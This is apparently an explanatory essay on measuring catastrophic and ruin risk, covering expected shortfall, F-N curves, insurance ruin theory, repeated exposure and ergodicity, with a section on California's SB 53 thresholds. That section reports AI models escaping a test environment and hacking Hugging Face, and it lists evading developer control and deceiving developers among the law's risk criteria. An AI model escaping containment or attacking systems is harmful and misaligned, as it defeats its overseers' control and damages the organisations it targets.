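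If a technology lowered α from 2 to 1.1, value at risk would rise about threefold and the mean more than fivefold, but expected shortfall would rise almost nineteenfold. Someone who measured only value at risk would miss most of the change.

This sensitivity makes expected shortfall hard to estimate reliably. Moving α from 1.1 to 1.3 cuts the ratio from 11 to about 4.3, and an error of that size is easy to make when estimating α from past attacks. Real losses also have an upper limit, so when the calculated expected shortfall is infinite, the practical answer depends on where the analyst sets that limit, and few records of past attacks are good enough to determine it.

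### Checking forecasts of expected shortfall

Banks check their risk forecasts by *backtesting*, or comparing past forecasts with the losses that followed. For value at risk at the 95 per cent level, they can count how often losses exceeded the forecast and see whether the rate is close to one in twenty. Expected shortfall is harder to check, for both technical and practical reasons.

A summary of a distribution is *elicitable* if some scoring rule gives forecasters their best average score only when they report its true value. The mean is elicitable, because a forecaster penalised by the squared error does best by reporting the mean. Value at risk is usually elicitable too. If a forecaster is charged 95 pence for every pound by which the loss exceeds the forecast, and 5 pence for every pound by which it falls short, the best forecast is the loss that has a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded,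 which is the 95 per cent value at risk.

Tilmann Gneiting, in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts (2009)*, showed that no scoring rule always makes the true expected shortfall the best forecast, which means that expected shortfall is not elicitable. As *What is the best risk measure in practice? (2013)* explains, his proof uses the fact that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, every mixture of them must have that value too. The attack with a 4 per cent chance of costing 100 has an expected shortfall of 80, and so does a certain loss of 80. If a coin toss decides which of the two a firm faces, the worst 5 per cent of cases contain 2 percentage points with a loss of 100 and 3 with a loss of 80, so expected shortfall is 88. A scoring rule that made 80 the best forecast for both distributions would also make 80, rather than 88, the best forecast for the coin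 toss.

Some researchers concluded that nobody could backtest expected shortfall. In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) accept that testing whether a forecast is correct does not require elicitability. Elicitability matters when a regulator wants to know which of two forecasts is better. The regulator can then score expected shortfall and value at risk together, because the pair is elicitable even though expected shortfall alone is not. Fissler and Ziegel had proved this joint elicitability in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015).

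The pair works because expected shortfall becomes an ordinary average once value at risk is known. If v is the value at risk, then

ES_p = v + E[max(L − v, 0)]/p

and each year's loss provides one observation of the quantity on the right. *Multinomial VaR Backtests (2016)* takes a different route and tests value at risk at several levels at once. Since expected shortfall is an average of values at risk, this checks it indirectly.

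Fissler and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in 10,000 simulations of 250 observations each. When a bank used a crude model although a better-informed standard one was available, the traditional tests of correctness tended to accept the crude model. Comparing the two models' scores exposed the problem. They also suggest reversing the burden of proof, so that the bank must show that its model beats the standard one, rather than the regulator having to show that the bank's model is wrong.

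Joint scoring doesn't solve the practical problem of too little data. For the attack with a 4 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100, v is 0, and the yearly observation is 0 in 96 years out of 100 and 2,000 in the other four. These observations average out to the correct figure of 80 in the long run, but after a century the average would still typically be off by about 39. A bank gets 250 trading days of data a year, while a country trying to measure its worst years for cyberattacks gets one observation a year, and the technology may change completely before it has ten.

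### Frequency-fatality curves

Engineers who regulate chemical plants, dams and flood defences have dealt with rare disasters for decades. Their main tool is the *frequency-fatality curve*, or F-N curve. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) describes how an analyst adds up, for each number of deaths N, the frequencies of all accidents that would kill at least N people, and plots the totals on logarithmic scales. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and compare the curve with it.

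TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general form of the line:

frequency of N or more deaths ≤ C/N^k

C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with at least one death, and −k is the slope of the limit on the logarithmic graph. Dutch rules for hazardous industrial sites use C = 1 in 1,000 per year and a slope of −2. The table compares this limit with a line that starts at the same point but has a slope of −1.

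| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers call a slope of −1 risk-neutral because an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. For a system exactly on that line, accidents killing 10 to 100 people add as many expected deaths as accidents killing 100 to 1,000. A slope of −2 is risk-averse, and each tenfold increase in accident size adds only a tenth as many expected deaths as the previous one. The limit line is a Pareto tail with α equal to k. With a slope of −1, expected deaths on the line are finite only because the number of people who could die is finite.

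The Dutch line is a reference point more than a strict limit, since authorities must justify the risk at a site whether it is above or below the line. For flood protection, a Dutch advisory committee proposed a national criterion that limits the expected number of deaths plus three standard deviations. A hazard with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person has the same expected toll, 0.01 deaths a year, as a hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100. But their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1, so the proposed measure is about 0.3 for the first hazard and 3 for the second.

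Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Suppose one plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills ten people and has a yearly chance of 1.1 in 100,000. It narrowly fails the Dutch test. A second plant, whose risk is exactly on the line for every accident size, passes even though its expected death toll is about 15 times as high and it could kill thousands. Dividing a site also changes the result, because two plants that each just meet the limit would break it if the regulator treated them as one.

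Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. Each accident gets a score for how bad it is, and the score for 1,000 deaths can be more than 1,000 times the score for one. This removes the inconsistency, but someone still has to decide how fast the scores should rise with the number of deaths.

### Single-incident thresholds for AI

Laws on advanced AI use a simpler way of picking out the tail. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

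- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using the models internally.

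Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025. Moses (*California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026) still listed it in November 2026 as the state's main law on frontier AI, and Ziosi and co-authors (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) write that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law and New York's amended law both take effect on 1 January 2027 and define catastrophic risk almost exactly as California's does. KPMG (2026) gives a threshold of 50 people for all three states, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 100 for New York.

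To calculate value at risk, an analyst fixes a probability and finds the corresponding loss. Legislators instead fixed the loss in these thresholds, so the quantity of interest is the probability of exceeding it. Unlike the Dutch rule, SB 53 sets no numerical limit on that probability, so developers and regulators must judge which risks are foreseeable and material.

A single threshold is easy to understand, and it directs attention to outcomes that an average could hide. But it shares the main defect of value at risk, because it counts an incident that kills 51 people the same as one that kills everyone. It also leaves out harm that builds up over many smaller incidents. A thousand separate cyberattacks that each did $10 million of damage would do $10 billion in total, but none would reach $1 billion.

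Another limitation is that the act's reporting rules depend mostly on actual harm. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the act did not require OpenAI to disclose the event, and that OpenAI made it public itself. The company has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information, whether or not the damage comes near $1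 billion. Near misses like the Hugging Face hack are some of the best evidence about the tail, and a reporting rule based mostly on harm will leave much of that evidence unreported.

### Expected shortfall as a stand-in for ruin

We can learn from records of large losses short of ruin, but we have no record of human extinction. If the same weaknesses cause large losses and ruin, a technology that reduces expected shortfall should also make ruin less likely. This is the best reason to use expected shortfall in place of the probability of ruin, and it is a good reason for many organisations. For example, a hospital that could survive its worst 1 per cent of years is probably safer from closure than one that could not.

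Expected shortfall and the probability of ruin can still move in opposite directions, even when all losses come from a single distribution. Suppose that a loss above $1 trillion means ruin, and that losses from attacks follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10 million and α = 2. A new technology then changes the minimum to $1 million and α to 1.5. Expected shortfall at the 95 per cent level falls from $89 million to $22 million, but the probability that an attack causes ruin rises tenfold, from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion.

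Events much rarer than the chosen percentile have little influence on expected shortfall. If the measure averages the worst share p of cases, and ruin has a smaller probability q, ruin makes up only q/p of those cases. Suppose ruin has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and is counted as a loss of $10 trillion, while the other years in the worst 5 per cent have an average loss of $10 billion. Ruin then makes up 0.02 per cent of the worst cases and adds about $2 billion, so expected shortfall is roughly $12 billion. A technology that doubled the chance of ruin but cut the other losses by a quarter would reduce expected shortfall to about $11.5 billion. Choosing a more extreme percentile gives ruin more weight but leaves fewer observations for estimating the rest of the tail.

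Expected shortfall also doesn't measure whether a victim can recover. If all 1,000 shops were like the one with £15,000 in savings and no credit, the nine large burglaries of the first year would raise closures from one to ten. The sums stolen would be the same as if every shop could restock, so an expected shortfall calculated from them would also be the same.

Subadditivity, the property that makes expected shortfall attractive to banks, can also mislead here. Suppose two firms each hold reserves of 40 and face independent attacks, each with a 4 per cent chance of costing 100. If the firms stay separate, the chance that both fail is 0.16 per cent. If they merge, a single successful attack exceeds their joint reserves of 80, so the chance of losing everything is 7.84 per cent, 49 times as high. Yet the merger reduces their total expected shortfall from 160 to 103.2.

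Finally, expected shortfall requires assigning a finite loss to ruin. If the loss is infinite, every technology with any chance of causing ruin has an infinite expected shortfall, and the measure cannot rank them. With a finite loss, the ranking depends on both the size of that loss and the percentile. In the shop example, closures rose from one to three while burglaries fell. The table shows how large the loss from a closure must be before the second year counts as worse.

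| Measure | Price of closure above which the second year is worse |
|---|---|
| Overall average loss | £65,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5 per cent | £40,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 per cent | £39,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1 per cent | No price is high enough |

If closure is priced at £50,000, the overall average loss falls, but expected shortfall for the worst 5 per cent rises from £5,400 to £5,800. Two analysts who agreed on the losses and the price of closure could therefore still disagree about whether the shops were better off, depending on which measure they used. In the last row, the worst 0.1 per cent is a single shop in each year, and both of those shops closed for good. Expected shortfall therefore equals the price of closure in both years, and the two additional closures do not affect it.

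## What counts as ruin, and how do small chances of it add up?

Ruin always applies to a particular system. A shop can close for good while the rest of its street stays in business, so an analyst has to name the system before estimating how likely its ruin is.

An insurance company is ruined when its reserves fall below zero. *Subsidising Inclusive Insurance to Reduce Poverty* (2021) treats a poor household as ruined when its capital falls below a critical level. Below that level the household can't save, so its capital stops growing and it never escapes poverty without outside help. Whether its poverty is permanent therefore depends partly on whether its neighbours or government help.

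For a state, the usual example of ruin is conquest, though even conquest can be reversed. Poland disappeared from the map in 1795 and returned in 1918. One event can also ruin a small system and spare a larger one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives the example of the European inventions that made ocean voyages and distant wars possible, which destroyed civilisations in the Americas and Australia while humanity as a whole survived. Unlike a household or a state, humanity has nobody outside it who could help.

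### Three endpoints and a lower bar

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three kinds of ruin for humanity:

- *Extinction.* No living humans remain. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify.
- *Irreversible collapse.* People survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- *Permanent disempowerment.* People permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and any realistic way of regaining it. They might still be numerous and prosperous.

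All three require permanence, which is hard to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that it never will. Anyone who claims that a collapse is irreversible has to explain why the society could never recover. An observer in 1900 could easily have concluded that Poland was gone for good, but it became independent again in 1918.

Bostrom sets a lower threshold, "civilizational devastation", which covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He chose this threshold because he wanted to know what could justify drastic measures such as much greater surveillance or a form of world government. People who distrust such measures might still accept them to prevent a nuclear holocaust,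 even one that humanity would survive.

Devastation in Bostrom's sense is a tail loss rather than ruin, because the world could recover from it. An estimate of its probability is therefore not an estimate of the probability of ruin, although the two are related.

### From catastrophe to ruin

Sienicki and Sienicki write the relationship as a sum. Let p be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe in some period, and Q the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if the catastrophe happens. Then

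probability of ruin = p × (1 − Q) + probability of ruin without a catastrophe

The last term matters mainly for disempowerment, which could happen without any one disaster to mark it. Governments and firms might hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until nobody could take the decisions back.

Suppose that in the next century there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, that 5 per cent of catastrophes would be unrecoverable, and that ruin without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.1 per cent. The total probability of ruin is 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.001, or 0.2 per cent, and half of that comes from ruin without a catastrophe. Now suppose that better defences halve the chance of catastrophe, but mostly by stopping the milder ones, so that 8 per cent of the remaining catastrophes are unrecoverable. The probability of ruin falls only to 0.18 per cent. Ruin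 has become less likely even though the remaining catastrophes are, on average, less likely to be followed by recovery, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging a policy by Q alone.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament on existential risk to infer what people believe about Q. Someone who gives a 5 per cent chance to a major pandemic by 2100 and also a 5 per cent chance to extinction by pandemic must believe every such pandemic would kill everyone. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave about 1 per cent to such a catastrophe and at most 0.01 per cent to extinction. These figures imply that at most about one such catastrophe in a hundred would end in extinction.

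### Would civilisation recover?

Luisa Rodriguez makes the most detailed case that the collapse of civilisation is unlikely to lead fairly directly to human extinction. She considers extinction exceedingly unlikely after a pandemic that killed half of all people, and very unlikely after a nuclear war that killed 90 per cent and caused a nuclear winter. Even if 99.99 per cent of people died, leaving 800,000, she considers it fairly unlikely. She puts the chance of extinction above 50 per cent only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

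One reason she gives is that people lived for many thousands of years without modern technology, in almost every climate. Survivors would also have leftover food and tools to live on while they learned to farm and fish. And they would live in scattered groups, all of which would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. In her example, there are 8 million survivors, and each group, whatever its size, has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all n groups die out is 0.99ⁿ.

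| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez doubts that a group of 100,000 would face such poor odds. The assumption that each group's fate is independent of the others' is weaker still, as she acknowledges. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a common cause would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5 per cent however many groups there were. A hostile AI system that kept looking for survivors would be such a cause, as would an engineered disease that kept spreading, but drought and local disease would not.

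Pessimists can also argue that people cope badly without familiar support. More than 100 well-equipped explorers on the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people today farm for subsistence, and that even if only a tenth of them could carry on, tens of millions would have the skills they needed. Some experts still expect civilisation to collapse if half the population or less died, because global supply chains are so fragile. Her conclusion is compatible with this, since collapse need not lead to extinction.

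Her analysis leaves aside centuries of stagnation, a second catastrophe, and recovery into a permanent tyranny, which are the harder questions for irreversible collapse. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If such a world destroyed itself, people would remember or rediscover how to make the bomb, and the danger would return as soon as they could make glass and electricity again. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a similar point about milder setbacks. If a shock returned the world to the conditions of 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

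The evidence suggests that the human species would have a high chance of surviving almost any disaster that does not keep killing people afterwards, but it gives much less reason to be confident that the survivors would rebuild an advanced civilisation and keep it.

### The mathematics of ruin

Actuaries have studied the probability of ruin for more than a century. Their basic model, named after the Swedish mathematicians Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér, follows an insurer's reserves over time. As Klüppelberg, Kyprianou and Maller (2004), in *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Lévy Insurance Risk Processes*, set it out (with c here for the rate of income),

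reserves at time t = u + ct − total losses up to t

The insurer starts with reserves of u and receives income at a steady rate c. Losses arrive at random, on average λ a year, and their sizes are independent with a mean of m. The ruin probability ψ(u) is the chance that reserves *ever* fall below zero.

Average losses are λm a year. To have any chance of avoiding ruin forever, the insurer needs an income above that:

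c > λm

An insurer whose income does not exceed its average losses is certain to be ruined eventually, whatever its initial reserves. Even when income exactly equals average losses, reserves fluctuate without limit and eventually reach zero. Actuaries call the margin of income above average losses the safety loading, and *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* shows how it keeps the probability of ruin below 1.

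With a positive margin, and if very large losses are rare enough, Lundberg's bound applies:

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

R is the positive number that solves λ(E[e^(RY)] − 1) = cR, where Y is the size of one loss. With this R, the average of e^(−R × reserves) stays at its starting value, e^(−Ru). Reserves are negative at ruin, so e^(−R × reserves) is above 1 in every case of ruin. The probability of ruin therefore can't exceed e^(−Ru), because those cases alone would then push the average above its starting value.

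*Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives R = (c − λm)/(mc) for losses with an exponential distribution, a standard light-tailed choice. The exact ruin probability is then (λm/c) × e^(−Ru).

Two firms can have the same expected damage but very different chances of ruin. Suppose each starts with £20 million, earns £1.2 million a year and loses £1 million a year on average. The first suffers about one attack a year, costing £1 million on average. Its R is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167 per million pounds, and its chance of ever being ruined is 3 per cent. The second suffers an attack only once in ten years, costing £10 million on average. Its R is a tenth as large, and its chance of ruin is 60 per cent.

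### One huge loss

Lundberg's bound fails when losses are heavy-tailed, because no suitable R exists. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) describes the principle of a single big jump, which replaces it. One enormous loss typically ruins a firm with heavy-tailed losses, whereas a firm with light-tailed losses usually fails through an unlucky run of them. Modellers use heavy-tailed distributions for earthquakes, storms and terrorist attacks.

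For large reserves, *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the approximation

ψ(u) ≈ λ/(c − λm) × ∫ᵤ^∞ P(Y > z) dz

After t years, a firm that has avoided disaster typically holds u + (c − λm)t. Its chance of ruin in the following year is roughly λ times the probability that a single loss exceeds that amount. Adding up these chances over all future years gives the integral in the formula.

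The table keeps income at £1.2 million a year and average losses at £1 million. The heavy-tailed losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, and their ruin probabilities come from the approximation.

| Losses | Reserves of £100m | Reserves of £200m | Reserves of £400m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year, averaging £1m, light tail | 1 in 20 million | Below 1 in 100 trillion | Negligible |
| One in ten years, averaging £10m, light tail | 16% | 3% | 0.1% |
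| One a year, averaging £1m, heavy tail | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Doubling the reserves makes ruin from light-tailed losses far less likely, but only halves the risk from these heavy-tailed ones. According to *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema* (2025), as an insurer's portfolio grows, the chance that a single claim ruins it approaches zero only if its capital grows faster than the typical largest claim.

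### Reserves and income in a society under attack

A society's reserves are whatever it can lose and still function. They include food stocks, spare hospital beds, backup computer systems, people who can do essential jobs, and regions that can manage without one another. Its income is the rate at which it repairs and adds to them. A change in the offense-defense balance can affect how often attacks happen, how much is lost or how quickly the society repairs the damage. An AI tool that blocked most small attacks but made rare attacks larger could move a society from the first row of the table to the second without changing expected damage.

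The analogy has several weaknesses. Reserves in the model are a single sum of money, but a city can't replace lost electricity with stored grain. Losses in the model arrive independently at a constant average rate, whereas attackers can wait until a society is weak and then exploit the same flaw repeatedly. Ruin in the model can happen only when a loss arrives, so the model can't represent gradual disempowerment.

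Losses may also grow with the size of the system. A drought takes a share of a farm's animals, not a fixed number, and a flaw in widely used software damages a share of the economy. In *On the Impact of Insurance on Households Susceptible to Random Proportional Losses*, Henshaw, Ramirez and colleagues (2023) study households that lose a random proportion of their capital. They also use "household" for villages and tribes. For a common family of loss distributions, they prove that the risk of falling into permanent poverty shrinks only as a power of initial capital. Extra reserves therefore protect much less than they would if the risk shrank exponentially, as in Lundberg's bound, which is what earlier researchers had expected.

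Suppose a household in the model earns 20 per cent of its capital each year and pays insurance premiums equal to 4 per cent of its capital. The premiums slow its growth by a fifth and raise the critical level of capital by a quarter, because its income must now cover them as well as its basic needs. Insurance therefore reduces the risk for households with some capital to spare, but can increase it for those just above the critical level. A society close to collapse could face the same problem with expensive defences.

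### Repeated exposure

The best-known argument for giving special treatment to ruin comes from Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. A small risk of ruin may look reasonable as a one-off, they argue, but the same reasoning will make the next one look reasonable too. If each exposure has a probability p of causing ruin, the chance of ruin in n exposures is

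1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A risk of 1 in 10,000, taken 10,000 times, gives 63 per cent. A hazard (the chance of ruin in the next period, given survival so far) of 0.1 per cent a year gives 9.5 per cent over a century, 63 per cent over a thousand years and more than 99.99 per cent over ten thousand. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". (They also argue that ruin has infinite cost, which is a separate claim.)

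Judging repeated risks one at a time is a common mistake. A government that approves dangerous experiments individually, because each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, has in effect adopted a policy, and should judge that policy by its total risk. Risks also add up when many actors take them at once. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which each of many actors has a small yearly chance of using a technology that would end it. A thousand actors, each with a yearly chance of one in a million, create a combined risk of about 0.1 per cent a year. If a constant number of actors gave the civilisation an even chance of lasting 600 years, increasing that number by 1 per cent a year would cut the period to about 190 years. Technology that lets more people carry out destructive attacks therefore raises the total risk even if nobody becomes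 more inclined to attack.

But the conclusion that ruin is inevitable requires the hazard to stay above some fixed level, or at least not to fall too quickly. Over a long period the chance of survival is approximately

e^(−sum of the yearly hazards)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the continuous form of this formula to show that long-run survival is possible exactly when the sum is finite. If an annual hazard of 0.1 per cent shrinks by 2 per cent a year, the sum is 0.001/0.02, or 0.05. The chance of ruin over all future time is then about 5 per cent.

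| Yearly hazard, starting near 0.1% | Ruin within 100 years | Ruin within 1,000 years | Ruin ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1% a year | 16% | Almost certain | Certain |
| Stays constant | 9.5% | 63% | Certain |
| Shrinks by 2% a year towards 0.001% | 4.3% | 5.8% | Certain |
| Shrinks by 2% a year towards zero | 4.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 0.5% | 0.7% | Certain |

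A risk of ruin that recurs every year does not always make ruin certain, although Taleb and colleagues appeal to "the ruin theorems" to argue that it does. In the insurance model, the firm with small yearly losses faces some risk every year but has only a 3 per cent chance of ruin over an unlimited future, because its reserves tend to grow and its yearly risk falls.

The word "inevitable" is also misleading for the last row of the table, where ruin is certain eventually but has a probability of only about 1.4 per cent after a million years. Treating every risk as inevitable would hide large differences between constant hazards as well. Over a century, a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year means a 9.5 per cent chance of ruin and 0.01 per cent a year means 1 per cent, and anyone alive today has good reason to prefer the lower figure.

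Taleb and colleagues make an exception for risks whose probability is practically zero, such as the ordinary variations of nature. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year. If the annual risk stayed constant at that upper limit, the chance of extinction over a million years would be 68 per cent. Calling such a risk practically zero therefore requires choosing a relevant period, and once a period is chosen, the size of a risk matters as well as its existence.

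### The time of perils

Whether the hazard will fall is a question of fact. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", in which they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. Those that survive would then be fairly safe.

*High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines how short such a period would have to be. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. The risk afterwards must also be very low, since even 1 per cent a century would make ruin more likely than not within 7,000 years.

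Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments establish a drop of this size. Sagan and others hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how. Greater international unity, for example, would give decision-makers reason to care about everyone's safety, not only their own country's. But several countries contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so Thorstad reckons that unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to them.

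Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the hazard could rise at first and later fall towards zero, even if each new technology is dangerous in itself. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft for treating consumption as the source of danger, when the risks that worry most pessimists come from technology. The 2024 version makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers this criticism. Thorstad's other main objection still applies. Safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others, and real governments may spend far less than the model's ideal planner.

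A hazard can also rise with wealth. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI accelerates growth and nobody reduces the risks. The hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth raises it by the same amount every year and makes eventual ruin certain.

Stopping technological progress would not necessarily help, because a world that stopped at a dangerous level of technology would face the same danger year after year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version of their paper, argue that once any risky technology exists, the rate of progress that minimises total risk is usually above zero. This argument works best for *state risk*, the danger of living with a technology, and less well for *transition risk*, the danger of developing it. If each new invention is like a pull of the trigger in Russian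 roulette, going faster only makes the same pulls happen sooner, while stopping avoids the remaining ones.

Much depends on whether protection against a weapon eventually becomes available. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and closes when affordable protection arrives. If no protection is possible and the discovery is never forgotten, the vulnerability stays open permanently.

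This affects how an analyst should compare defences. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. One defence halves it immediately and has no further effect, while another shrinks it by 2 per cent every year. After ten years the hazard is 0.05 per cent with the immediate cut and 0.08 per cent with the gradual one, so the immediate cut looks better. But the chance of ruin over a century is 4.9 per cent with the immediate cut and 4.2 per cent with the gradual one. Over a thousand years the chances are 39 per cent and 4.9 per cent respectively.

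## Does ergodicity show that averages mislead?

Expected damage is an average over many possible outcomes, but a firm or a civilisation lives through only one sequence of events. The physicist Ole Peters argues that economists have confused this kind of average with what happens to one party over time, and that a gamble with a favourable average can impoverish almost everyone who keeps taking it. If he is right, a technology that lowers expected damage could still leave a typical victim worse off.

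His argument depends on the difference between two averages. An *ensemble average* is the average outcome across many copies of a system at one time, and a *time average* is the average outcome of one system over a long time. A thousand people who each roll a die once will average about 3.5, and so will one person who rolls it a thousand times. A process is *ergodic* if the two averages agree.

### Peters's coin

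In Peters's best-known example, a player bets all their wealth on a fair coin toss. Heads raises it by 50 per cent and tails cuts it by 40 per cent, so the average gain per round is 5 per cent, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05.

A player who starts with £100 could have £225, £90, £90 or £36 after two rounds. These average £110.25, but three of the four sequences lose money. In a long game, heads and tails come up about equally often, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In the long run, one player's wealth is therefore multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.949, a round, which is a loss of about 5.1 per cent.

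After 100 rounds, the mean is about 131 times the original stake, but the median is about 0.5 per cent of it, and only 14 per cent of players finish ahead. Fewer than 2 players in 1,000 throw at least 65 heads, yet their winnings make up more than nine tenths of the mean. After 1,000 rounds, only about 1 player in 7,000 is ahead. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) states that the expected return grows exponentially while the most likely return shrinks exponentially, at about the same rate.

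Players can avoid this by betting less. If a player stakes a fraction F of current wealth each time, one head and one tail together multiply wealth by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

which is highest when F is 0.25.

| Share of wealth staked each round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 131 × the starting sum | 0.005 × |
| 50% | 11.8 × | 1 × |
| 25% | 3.5 × | 1.9 × |
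| 0% | 1 × | 1 × |

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, let a standard learning algorithm choose the stake. Starting with wealth of 100, it finished 1,000 rounds with a median of 0.00025. When they rewarded it for changes in the logarithm of wealth instead, the median was 5,645. The first version still had the higher mean over a million test runs, so it had not failed at its task.

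### The claims

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that an expected value is meaningful only for a group that shares its resources, or for a quantity whose average over time matches its expected value. That quantity depends on how the gamble repeats. If each toss of the coin adds 50p or takes away 40p, however rich the player is, the quantity is the change in wealth, and its average of 5p a round is a good guide to the long run. If each toss multiplies wealth, the quantity is the change in the *logarithm* of wealth, and its average is negative.

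They therefore propose that a rational person maximises the time-average growth of wealth. On this view, economists don't need a utility function, which describes how much a person values different amounts of money. In a 2019 article quoted in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020), Peters goes further and accuses mainstream economic theory of "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity".

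Taleb makes a related point with Russian roulette. If many people each play once for a large prize, about five in six collect it. An analyst looking only at the average winnings might call the game attractive. But one person who keeps playing has a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds and a 1 per cent chance of surviving 25.

### Losses that compound and losses that end the game

The coin and the revolver are easily confused. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, write that maximising expected value in the coin game eventually ruins all players. Yet wealth in that game never reaches zero, and a player down to 52p could recover with enough heads. The harm comes from compounding, since a player who loses 40 per cent needs a 67 per cent gain to get back to the start. Staking a smaller share of wealth on each toss solves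 the problem.

Death is an absorbing state in Russian roulette, and the game would be just as deadly if the prizes never compounded. Staking less money doesn't help unless it also lowers the chance of being shot.

The two problems also show up in different statistics. The median shows the problem with Peters's coin within two rounds, but it can miss a risk of ruin for decades. Suppose an economy grows by 5 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of ruin each year. The median outcome rises for 68 years, to almost 28 times the starting level, and then drops to zero in year 69, when the chance of having survived falls below one half.

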